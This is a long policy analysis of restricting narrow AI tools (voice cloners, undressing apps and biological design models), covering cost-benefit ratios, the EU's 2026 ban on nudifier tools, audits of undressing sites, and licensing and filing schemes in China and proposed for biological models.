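| Crude filter on what the voice may say | 5% | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 0.5 |
| Ban that 60% of frauds survive | 40% | 100% | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.8 |

The tool and its dangers are the same in all three rows, so a high value ratio is not enough to justify a restriction. The filter does more damage than the fraud it prevents. The ban does too, because honest users obey it and most criminals don't.

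The accurate check stops 500 frauds but also blocks 50,000 legitimate uses, so about 99 per cent of the uses it blocks are innocent. It still scores well because a fraud costs 2,000 times what an ordinary use is worth. But some people may value the tool at far more than the $1 average. If the blocked 5 per cent of legitimate uses included most of those by ALS patients trying to save their voices, the loss would be much greater than $50,000.

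A restriction can also score highly yet prevent little harm. One that stopped 1 per cent of frauds and 0.01 per cent of legitimate uses would score 200 but prevent only $20,000 of harm. Policymakers therefore need to consider total harm prevented as well as the ratio.

Real figures for targetedness are rare. Anderljung and Hazell cite OpenAI's 2023 program for identifying AI-written text, which caught 26 per cent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. They thought this ratio of about 2.9 might be too low to be useful. They expected keyword filters on image generators to do worse, flagging more innocent requests than harmful ones.

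### Why undressing tools are the easy case

A ban that everyone obeyed would stop all uses, good and bad, so its targetedness ratio would be 1. The case for a ban would then depend only on the value ratio, which is very high for undressing tools because any adult who wants a nude picture of themselves has other ways to get one. Anderljung and Hazell write that for such a tool, it is "a blessing, not a curse" that a restriction may wipe out the tool's entire value.

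Evidence about who appears in these images supports that judgement. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of image models adapted to depict a particular person, found that users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Of the more than 2,000 models that the researchers examined in detail, 96 per cent targeted women. The subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with small followings.

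*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined the text of 1,000 opening posts on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual material. It classed 86 per cent as requests for fake images of real people. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom the posts often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

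All three conditions hold in this case. Acting at the later stages does little for these victims, because removing a picture doesn't undo the humiliation once classmates have seen it, and the site's operator is usually anonymous.

Restrictions are still imperfect because software can't tell whether the person in a photo has consented. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that companies hosting image generators can already detect nudity and could probably block most explicit output, but they have no general way to block only the images made without consent. Companies that want to stop the abuse therefore have to refuse nudes altogether. That would be a crude filter on many tools, but here it would block little of value.

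### Why biological design tools are the hard case

The same calculation gives no clear answer for a biological tool. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers use the tool 10,000 times and each use is worth $10,000, for a total benefit of $100 million. Suppose also a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it to cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, which is also $100 million, so the value ratio is exactly 1.

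The choice then depends on the probability, which nobody knows. At one in 1,000, the value ratio is 10, and withdrawing the tool looks sensible. At one in 100,000, the ratio is 0.1, and withdrawal would destroy ten times as much value as it saved. There is no record of past disasters to show which figure is right, and the MegaSyn experiment provided little evidence of how often anyone would make a toxic molecule that a program had proposed.

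A precise restriction can be worthwhile even under the most optimistic of these guesses. If vetting users halved the chance of disaster and removed only 4 per cent of the legitimate benefit, its targetedness ratio would be 12.5. Multiplied by a value ratio of 0.1, that gives a score of 1.25, which is still above 1. The remaining question is whether anyone can restrict such a tool that precisely.

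For drug-design software, Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosted access, so that the developer could log requests and block any compound above a set level of predicted toxicity. Researchers working on antidotes need those outputs, so they could apply for approval. Such vetting is harder with biological tools, because the people best able to use a prediction about a dangerous virus include both vaccine designers and anyone with the skill to attempt a weapon.

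Later measures are also weak, because society can't easily defend every place where someone might release a toxin, and punishment comes too late for the victims. This strengthens the case for acting early, but not necessarily for restricting the model. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on the physical steps, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders, probably matter more. The journal version of their paper adds screening DNA orders as an example.

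### The case for regulating conduct

Some researchers think that rules should focus on what people do and on protecting the places where harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, looks like ordinary business correspondence, and the damage comes from the malicious link or attachment it tries to get the reader to open. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

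Voice cloning fits this argument well because the same recording of "I've lost my phone, can you send me some money?" could be used in a film or to defraud someone's grandmother over the phone. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which have improved over a couple of decades and work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

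Punishment also places the burden on the people who misuse a tool. A law against fraudulent impersonation places no burden on honest users of a voice cloner, while the check in the table blocked 50,000 legitimate uses to stop 500 frauds.

Restrictions may not last. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that efforts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*). It recommends resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, so that one failure doesn't expose everyone.

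Restricting a tool may achieve little when similar ones are freely available. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, so in April 2026 the company limited access to a small group of organisations to let them repair their systems first. According to *Model Panic*, a report from the American think tank R Street Institute, two security firms got comparable results within weeks using older models that anyone could download.

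### Replies to the rival view

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for tools with a single purpose. The developer of an email writer can't know what its users intend, but the operator of an undressing site has a very good idea. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that refusing to generate nudes is a worthwhile trade, although it blocks some consensual images. They also consider how much risk a new model adds to what people can already do, and cite work that found that open models add substantial risk for non-consensual sexual images but little for the automated detection of software flaws. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of its points but objects to the blanket rule. Some safeguards belong in the model, and others belong where people use it.

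Checks at the point of sale can also supply missing context. Voice-cloning software can't distinguish a film line from a fraud, but the company selling it can ask whether the speaker agreed and who is paying. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company hosting a model has an advantage here, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about its owner than any single request. They would like anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The resulting records make punishment easier, so restriction and punishment overlap as long as the developer keeps control of the model. The sharper disagreement is about whether developers should publish a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course for advanced models, in which developers release them more openly only after assessing the risks and demonstrating safety.

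A restriction prevents less harm if criminals can switch to other tools, but it may still be worthwhile. The accurate voice check in the table prevented $1 million of fraud. If 80 per cent of the frauds it blocked went ahead with a downloaded program, the check would prevent only $200,000 and its score would fall from 20 to 4. The score would fall to 1 only if 95 per cent went ahead. Rescorla, who mostly favours defences outside the model, makes a similar point about fake nudes. A determined user can always run a model at home, but strict limits on mainstream platforms make the images harder to produce and could cut their number significantly.

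People also move elsewhere in response to punishment. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later the fake-pornography site MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts in the sections for such images on three other sites. For comparison, they built a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on each site, chosen because it had followed the same trend beforehand.

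Posting did not fall. One site had about 737 more posts a week than expected from its comparison, and 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more. On the third site, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by about 100 a week, but two related categories did not change significantly.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of stopping, but their data probably reflect more than that. Posting on the first site began to climb in March, before either event and around the time Britain started enforcing its own online safety law. MrDeepfakes averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so its former users can hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on a single site. Better and cheaper tools may have been driving up demand anyway. The researchers also found no sign that the sites were removing anything, so the study tests the threat of punishment more than punishment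 itself. Still, its results give little support for relying on either a new criminal law or the closure of one forum.

Defences at the point of harm have drawbacks too, and many of them fall on potential victims. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that everyone now has to be more suspicious of video and audio because some of it is fake. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after hearing a fake of her daughter's voice say she was in legal trouble. People recognise each other by face and voice, and no secure alternative is in wide use. Phone companies can authenticate the number a call comes from, but that does little to protect someone who believes her daughter has borrowed a phone.

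### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that powerful AI could help people carry out terrible attacks but thinks that trying to keep it from them indefinitely would fail. She notes that the price of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the price of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may be available on a good gaming laptop within a couple of years.

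A government can watch the most advanced models by following the largest computing projects. But to keep a fixed ability out of reach, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it has to control more people and machines each year as the computing needed for it falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

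Her alternative is to use the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a model and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which to prepare. For biological threats she suggests more screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in biosecurity. Temporary restrictions fit this plan because they lengthen the buffer, as does better forecasting of coming abilities.

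Cybersecurity tests suggest that downloadable models can catch up with restricted ones within months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested general-purpose models on tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the best downloadable models performed about as well as restricted ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests, and they don't show how soon downloadable models will match the larger jump that Mythos made.

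People may not use the time they have to prepare. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a review of the months after the Mythos announcement, found that new models were uncovering software flaws faster but that repairs had not sped up to match. Toner expects some failures of this kind. She warns that the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build, especially if several new threats arrive at once, and calls for large projects to start urgently.

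Her scheme fits some narrow tools better than others. For voice cloning and undressing tools, the buffer has already run out, because capable versions run on home computers. Restricting the companies that sell these tools can still reduce the number of casual abusers, but banks, schools and phone companies have to assume that anyone can get a copy.

Biological tools raise a different problem. The buffer Toner describes exists because leading AI companies keep their newest models private for a while. When a university group publishes its model along with the research paper, attackers and defenders get the tool on the same day. To create a buffer, someone would have to act before publication, either by withholding the model or by limiting who can use it.

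## Does a ban on AI undressing tools work?

Undressing tools are the easiest narrow tools to justify banning, because the few people with a good use for them have other options. The European Union's ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with no compute threshold or exemption for small makers. Most of the largest undressing sites were still open to European visitors that morning. It is too early to judge the ban by its results, but the wording of the law, a test of the sites and earlier action against similar services suggest where it will run into problems.

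### How the EU came to ban them

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its deadlines. Weeks later, the large number of sexualised images generated by Grok on X led to calls for stronger protection, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both proposed using the omnibus to add undressing tools to Article 5, the AI Act's list of banned practices.

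Ireland was among the governments that pressed for the ban, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* gives much of the credit to Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who handled the bill. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported adding the ban because existing law mainly dealt with how platforms spread the images. They also wanted to require tools to request consent whenever they depict a real person, which goes further than the final text.

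Parliament approved the bill on 16 June 2026, as MLex's *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package* (2026) reported, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The bill became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### What the ban covers

The new Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It covers images, video and audio, so it could apply to a voice cloner that produces sexual recordings of a real person. A companion provision, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, with an exception only where national law recognises a legitimate reason, such as a criminal investigation.

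The person depicted must consent to the particular generation or manipulation, and that consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The user can't consent on their behalf. A woman who posts a holiday photo, or who once agreed to pose nude, has not consented to a fake nude.

The regulation's recitals, which explain its binding articles and precede them, set the limits of the ban. "Intimate" means the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, or exposed female breasts or nipples. The ban also covers sexually explicit activity. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable nude counts even if the setting is absurd, but a cartoon does not. Brightening an existing nude or changing its background is also allowed if the edit does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown.

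These limits leave out some of the abuse that prompted the ban. The ban generally doesn't cover an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini against her will if her intimate parts stay covered and the image shows no sexual activity. Many of the Grok images were roughly like this. The narrow definition protects clothes-fitting apps and ordinary photo editing, but victims may find these pictures nearly as humiliating as the images the ban covers.

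A second gap is that the ban on use applies only to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone using a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The ban covers an employee who makes a fake nude for work, but usually not a schoolboy who makes one from a classmate's photo at home, so his case is left to national criminal law.

### Two routes to liability for makers

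The AI Act calls the maker of a system its provider. Providers may still develop a model that can produce nudes, since the prohibition begins when they put a system on the market or into service, whether free or paid. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, sets out two situations in which a provider breaks the law.

- **Intended purpose:** the system's purpose is to generate the prohibited material.
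- **Inadequate safeguards:** the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The words "reproducible" and "modification" protect providers whose system produced a result that nobody can repeat, or was substantially rebuilt by someone else.

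The recitals list possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. A provider need not adopt all of them. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, even when users foreseeably try to get around them.

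That wording is softer than the article's requirement that safeguards "reliably prevent" the outcome, and neither gives a failure rate. For example, a hypothetical filter that stopped 99 per cent of 100,000 attempts a day would still let through 1,000 fake nudes. Regulators might disagree about whether that counts as the state of the art or a failure.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, so the ban began before the guidance was final. This is an inconvenience for a large company with lawyers, but a two-person startup with an image editor has to guess how much filtering is enough.

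### Three products under the test

A dedicated undressing website is the clearest case. The operator advertises the ability to remove clothes from a photo and may let users choose a sexual pose, which is strong evidence of intended purpose. Its best defence would be that the people depicted have consented, but under the recitals, a system built for intimate material should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, in line with EU data protection law. A tick-box is probably not enough, because it records only the user's claim about someone else. Regulators and courts have not yet ruled on this question.

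Unlike an undressing tool, a general image editor with weak filters has a lawful purpose, so a case against its provider would depend on inadequate safeguards. A regulator would have to show that ordinary users could repeatedly get nudes of real people, that the provider should have foreseen this, and that better protection was reasonably available. The provider's behaviour after the first complaints also matters, because the law requires it to correct misuse that it sees or hears about. A provider that runs the editor on its own servers can change the filters or close accounts, so it has little excuse for not fixing a known failure.

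The hardest case is an open-weight model that users must fine-tune before it will produce nudes of real people. Its original developer has a good argument that the abuse requires "significant technical modification." Anyone who packages the modified version as an undressing service becomes the provider of that service and is subject to the intended-purpose test.

But the law doesn't define "significant". Fine-tuning a model from scratch takes some skill, while adding a file that a volunteer has already prepared may take very little. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that almost 35,000 such variants were available on public platforms. Other people's work could therefore make a developer's model much easier to misuse. The recitals allow for this to some extent, since corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system and the way it was released, including open-source releases. A developer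 isn't expected to recall copies from other people's computers.

Published weights alone may not count as an AI system under the AI Act, which treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A university group that publishes only weights therefore probably faces less legal risk than one that publishes a ready-to-run program. An open-source licence gives no protection once a system falls under Article 5.

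### The fine for a small operator

The headline maximum is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Larger companies face whichever figure is higher. Under Article 99(6) of the AI Act, small and medium-sized enterprises, including startups, face whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. A site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most:

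0.07 × €2,000,000 = €140,000

| Company (illustrative) | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small undressing site | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Medium-sized firm | €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €1 billion | €70 million | €70 million |

Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the small-business category but are not yet large. The omnibus did not give them the lower figure for the practices that Article 5 prohibits, though it did for most other breaches of the Act.

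For the site in the first row, the maximum fine is less than four weeks' revenue. Lawmakers designed the lower figure to keep honest startups from going bankrupt over a mistake, but undressing sites benefit from it too. Under the amended Act, member states must also consider a small firm's economic viability when they set penalties. Even if a single firm had earned the whole $36 million that Indicator attributed to the undressing economy, its maximum fine would be about $2.5 million, and authorities would have to find the operator to collect it.

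The power to shut a service out of the market is therefore a bigger threat than the fine. EU product safety law lets authorities order the withdrawal of a product and, where nothing else would remove a serious risk, require internet companies to restrict access to a website. An order to restrict access can work even if the operator is anonymous or refuses to cooperate.

Which authority would enforce the ban depends on how the operator built the tool. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems embedded in the largest online platforms, so it would handle Grok on X. National authorities are responsible for independent undressing sites that use somebody else's model, and the European Union itself cites delays in setting up the AI Act's governance at national level. Enforcement may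 therefore be weakest against the sites that most clearly break the law.

### Indicator's audit of ten sites

On the morning the ban took effect, Indicator found that nine of the ten most-visited undressing websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million, according to estimates from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. These figures count visits, not people or images, so they don't show how many fakes the sites made.

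The reporters uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated image of a fictional person to all ten sites, to avoid exposing a real person.

| What happened to the test image | Sites, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Site rejected it because of its content | 0 |
| Site began undressing it without payment | 8 |
| Site displayed a nude result free of charge | 6 |

The sites' main response to the consent requirement seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had permission.

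This audit does not prove that any site broke the law. The ban protects identifiable people, and the test picture did not show a real person. An operator could also claim, however implausibly, that its software recognised the image as synthetic and would have blocked a real one. But the test does give some evidence about safeguards. A site that required proof of consent from the person depicted could not have processed this picture, because that person does not exist. Six of the sites produced a nude from it, so at least those six had no such check.

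A regulator may not need a victim's image to make its case. The law prohibits offering a system that is intended to produce this material, or that foreseeably does so without adequate safeguards, so a site's advertising and lack of safeguards are evidence. Proving that an operator's hidden filters don't work is harder. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators need either to see fully how the sites process uploads or to have a legal safe harbour for tests with real images that people have donated for testing.

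The October traffic also provides a rough baseline. If visits from the EU fall over the coming months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably having an effect. But counting only these ten sites would overstate that effect if traffic shifts to smaller ones.

### Laws against tools and laws against images

The EU ban applies before anyone makes a picture, while most other laws punish whoever made one, shared it or failed to take it down.

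Britain now has offences aimed at both undressing tools and the images they make. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, is police guidance on the new offences covering the tools. A "purported" image appears to show a real person's body but doesn't. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create or solicit an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try offences under this 2025 provision. She also finds that more countries are adopting offences based on consent alone, so prosecutors don't have to prove why someone made the image.

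| Law | Whom it targets | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act Article 5 | Makers of tools, and deployers | Bans tools intended for fake nudes or lacking adequate safeguards |
| UK, offences on image generators | Makers and suppliers of tools | Makes supplying an undressing tool a crime |
| England and Wales, 2025 Act | People who create or request an image | Makes doing so without consent a crime |
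| South Korea | Creators, owners, buyers and viewers of images | Up to 7 years in prison for creating, 3 for possessing or watching |
| Australia, federal law | People who transmit images | Up to 6 years, or 7 if they also made or altered the image |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish images, and platforms | Makes publishing a crime and requires removal within 48 hours |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed it in May 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Once a victim or her representative sends a request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

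A removal duty helps once an image is on a public platform, even if no one identifies the person who made it. But it applies only after the victim finds the image and complains, and it doesn't cover a fake nude that someone keeps or shows to friends on a phone. The act also doesn't stop the undressing site from selling its service, as long as the site doesn't publish the results.

Most US states also punish people who share sexual deepfakes, and California targets the companies that keep undressing services running. Its AB 621, signed in October 2025, lets victims and public prosecutors sue those who knowingly or recklessly help an undressing service. The law presumes that a company, such as a web host or payment firm, is doing so if it keeps providing an essential service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does.

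Laws against images depend on finding individual users, who far outnumber the tools. Tool bans have fewer targets, but the most important operators hide their names and may be in countries that won't help. The two kinds of law fill each other's gaps, so Britain, which combines them, can reach the schoolboy whom the AI Act leaves out. Laws against images are still uneven across the EU. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* pointed out that sexual deepfakes were not yet a stand-alone crime in Germany, where the justice ministry was drafting a bill.

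### What happens when regulators act

Some regulators have already got results with older laws. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the operator of an undressing site, £50,000 for failing to check that its visitors were adults. The same month, Australia's online safety regulator announced that a company behind some of the most widely used undressing services had blocked Australian users after an official warning. Those services had received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia.

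Both operators were unusual in being companies that the regulators could name. The Australian case also indicates that an operator may leave one country to protect its business in the others. If the ten sites in Indicator's audit left the whole EU, they would lose about a sixth of their visits, a loss that many might accept. Their withdrawal would take away the easiest way for curious teenagers in the EU to make a fake, but it would not make women elsewhere any safer.

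For the others, authorities have to work through intermediaries. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risks and what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. The requests are not findings of a breach, but the act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, which for any of these companies is thousands of times what a small undressing site could be made to pay.

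The new ban strengthens this kind of pressure. Previously, an online service's duty to act against sexual deepfakes depended partly on whether the country concerned had made them illegal. Now the tools themselves are illegal across the EU, so web hosts and app stores can no longer treat undressing services as lawful customers.

How much cutting off an operator's service providers achieves depends on whether the operator can replace them. The strongest example of success is MrDeepFakes, which closed after a service provider dropped it, although lost data also played a part and posting on rival forums rose afterwards. Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from its card processor, but users re-uploaded many of the models elsewhere.

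Operators can be persistent in advertising their tools. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind one undressing app, saying the company had kept getting ads onto Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed earlier ones. Eighteen months later, Mantzarlis and Shultz still found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites. Removing ads one at a time barely hinders an operator if it can open a new account.

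Indicator's December audit, like its earlier study, found that sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. At least two of the ten sites sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If those two sites rent the computers that run the model, an authority could also approach the cloud provider.

Pressure on payment firms can hurt lawful businesses, because a cautious firm may drop a whole category of customers rather than judge each case. In July 2025 the game shop itch.io removed all adult titles from its search results after its payment processors objected to some of them. A request that names an undressing site and includes evidence, as California's law provides for, should do less harm than a general warning about sexual content.

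The Commission's four requests cover the places where people find these tools, but not the services that keep the websites running, such as Cloudflare and payment companies. Blocking an app in a store does not affect a site that users reach through a browser.

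## Should small developers need a licence?

The EU's ban on undressing tools applies once someone offers a tool. Under a licensing rule, the maker would need official permission before offering it. That might suit voice-cloning tools and biological AI tools, which have too many good uses to ban but can do serious harm. However, many "licensing" proposals would require much less than permission, and the difference matters most to developers with few staff.

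### From registration to permission

A government can impose four duties on a developer, each heavier than the one before.

- **Registration:** the developer tells the regulator who it is and what it offers.
- **Notification:** the developer reports a particular event, such as training a large model or releasing it.
- **Pre-release testing:** the developer or an outside evaluator checks the model for dangerous abilities before release and reports the results.
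- **Permission:** the developer cannot release the model until the regulator agrees. Only this duty is a licence.

New York's register of large developers is an example of registration. President Biden's revoked reporting rule for large models was a form of notification.

To see what the duties might cost, suppose a five-person firm pays $10,000 a month per employee and has nothing to sell until it releases its model. The amounts of work in the table are invented.

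| Duty (illustrative) | Work involved | Cost to the firm | Main cost to a university lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | One person for a day | $500 | A form to fill in |
| Notification | One person for a week | $2,500 | A week away from research |
| Pre-release testing | One person for two months | $20,000 | Finding someone who knows how to test for misuse |
| Permission | The same tests, then a three-month wait | $170,000 | A rival may publish first |

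Waiting accounts for $150,000 of the last figure, so the regulator's speed matters more to this firm than the amount of paperwork. A large company would hardly notice the sum. A lab might lose no money, but a doctoral student whose result appears three months late may lose credit for it.

Registration gives officials a name and address, which they lack for most undressing sites. Anonymous operators won't register, but the rule still helps if web hosts and app stores must refuse unregistered tools. Notification lets officials prepare for a release. Testing can show developers a problem in time to fix it, but if they ignore the result, officials can't stop the release without the power to refuse permission or impose conditions.

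### China's rules on synthetic media

China has the closest working example of such duties for narrow tools. Its Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, which took effect on 10 January 2023, cover software that clones voices, swaps faces or generates images and video. They have no compute threshold, so they apply to a small face-swapping app as well as to a product from Alibaba.

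Providers have five main duties:

- File details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies that supply the underlying technology to such services must file too.
- Carry out a security assessment, in-house or through a specialist body, before offering tools that generate or edit faces or voices.
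- Verify users' real identities before letting them publish anything.
- Prompt anyone who edits a face or voice to inform the person concerned and get their separate consent.
- Label synthetic content, with a conspicuous label for fakes that could mislead the public, such as imitated voices and swapped faces.

China's filing duty is closer to notification than to a licence, because providers have until ten working days after launch to file. In August 2023 China added stricter rules for generative AI services open to the public. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file, and in practice officials test the models before launch, which comes close to requiring permission. Institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt, so a university lab can do research without filing.

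The consent rule is weaker than it sounds, because a provider only has to prompt its users, who are responsible for asking the person whose face or voice is used. The prompt resembles the checkboxes that Indicator found on undressing sites, although a Chinese provider should also know who ticked the box.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's first list of filed deep synthesis algorithms, in June 2023, had 41 entries, many of them from large companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Later lists had several hundred entries each, so the procedure has not been too hard for smaller companies to complete. Separately, 302 generative AI services had filed by the end of 2024.

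Many other products stayed outside the system. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against AI misuse, including services that had not filed, "one-click undressing" functions and the cloning of faces or voices without consent. In the first phase it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs that run inside larger apps, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. After two years of compulsory filing, thousands of offending products were still on the market. These figures count official actions, so they don't show whether fraud or sexual abuse fell.

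China's filing system made deep synthesis apps easier to remove. App stores have to check whether an app has completed its assessment and filing, and officials can act against an unfiled service without finding a victim or proving harm.

China has since extended the labelling rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms must check uploads for these labels. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and raises the maximum fines.

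Other countries could copy the app-store check more easily than China's other measures. Real-name verification relies on phone numbers tied to identity documents, and China can block foreign websites that ignore its rules. The filing duty also serves political censorship, since it applies to services according to their power to influence opinion. A voice cloner that criminals use for private phone calls may be more dangerous to its victims than a popular video app, but less likely to be covered.

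### Proposals for biological models

No country has a comparable system for biological AI tools. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, found no legally binding requirements in universities or companies to reduce the risk of misuse. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 models, fewer than 1.5 per cent of which had any safeguard against misuse.

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that governments require evaluation of a narrow class of advanced biological models. A model would qualify if its developer used very large amounts of both biological data and computation (for example, 10^26 operations), or if it used less computation on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new measurements linking changes in a virus's genes to its ability to spread.

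Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a US federal agency arrange an independent evaluation before release, with the power to impose safety measures. The agency would design the tests with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would start from a presumption in favour of openness but, depending on the results, could limit access to a model or require its developer to keep it on a server. Compulsory testing combined with a power to attach conditions comes very close to a licence for the few models the scheme covers.

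The computation trigger would currently cover almost no models, since even Evo 2 is far below it. The data trigger would also miss anyone who trains a model on public virus sequences, because those data aren't hard to obtain.

Later that year, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of the *Science* authors worked, proposed broader criteria. Its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommended scrutiny of models trained with more than 10^23 operations, models trained on highly sensitive data, and models whose developers claim that they have a "capability of concern", such as designing virus variants that evade immunity. Evo 2 would qualify on computation alone, and a model of any size could qualify if its developer claimed such a capability.

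Hanke and colleagues, also at Johns Hopkins, propose reviewing some biological tools before training begins. They argue that developers often know in advance what their model is for. EVEScape's developers, for example, built it to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. A review would take place if the developer could reasonably expect a capability of concern or planned to use sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and suggest precautions, which might be as simple as leaving out some data.

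University review boards, funders and company ethics boards would run these reviews, voluntarily at first. Hanke and colleagues want a legal requirement later if the reviews prove useful. A 2024 government policy recommended voluntary review of computer models that could directly help design a dangerous pathogen, but President Trump ordered its revision or replacement in May 2025. Officials had not released a new version when Hanke and colleagues wrote.

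*Deterrence by Resilience*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in August 2026, calls for a federal framework covering advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set thresholds for computation and biological capability. Developers would have to test for biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. CAISI or a similar body would set the testing standards. To reduce the cost to developers, the government could offer tax credits, some protection from lawsuits and priority access to federal test facilities.

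| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Very large computation and biological data, or scarce sensitive data | A federal agency | Evaluation before release, with conditions if needed |
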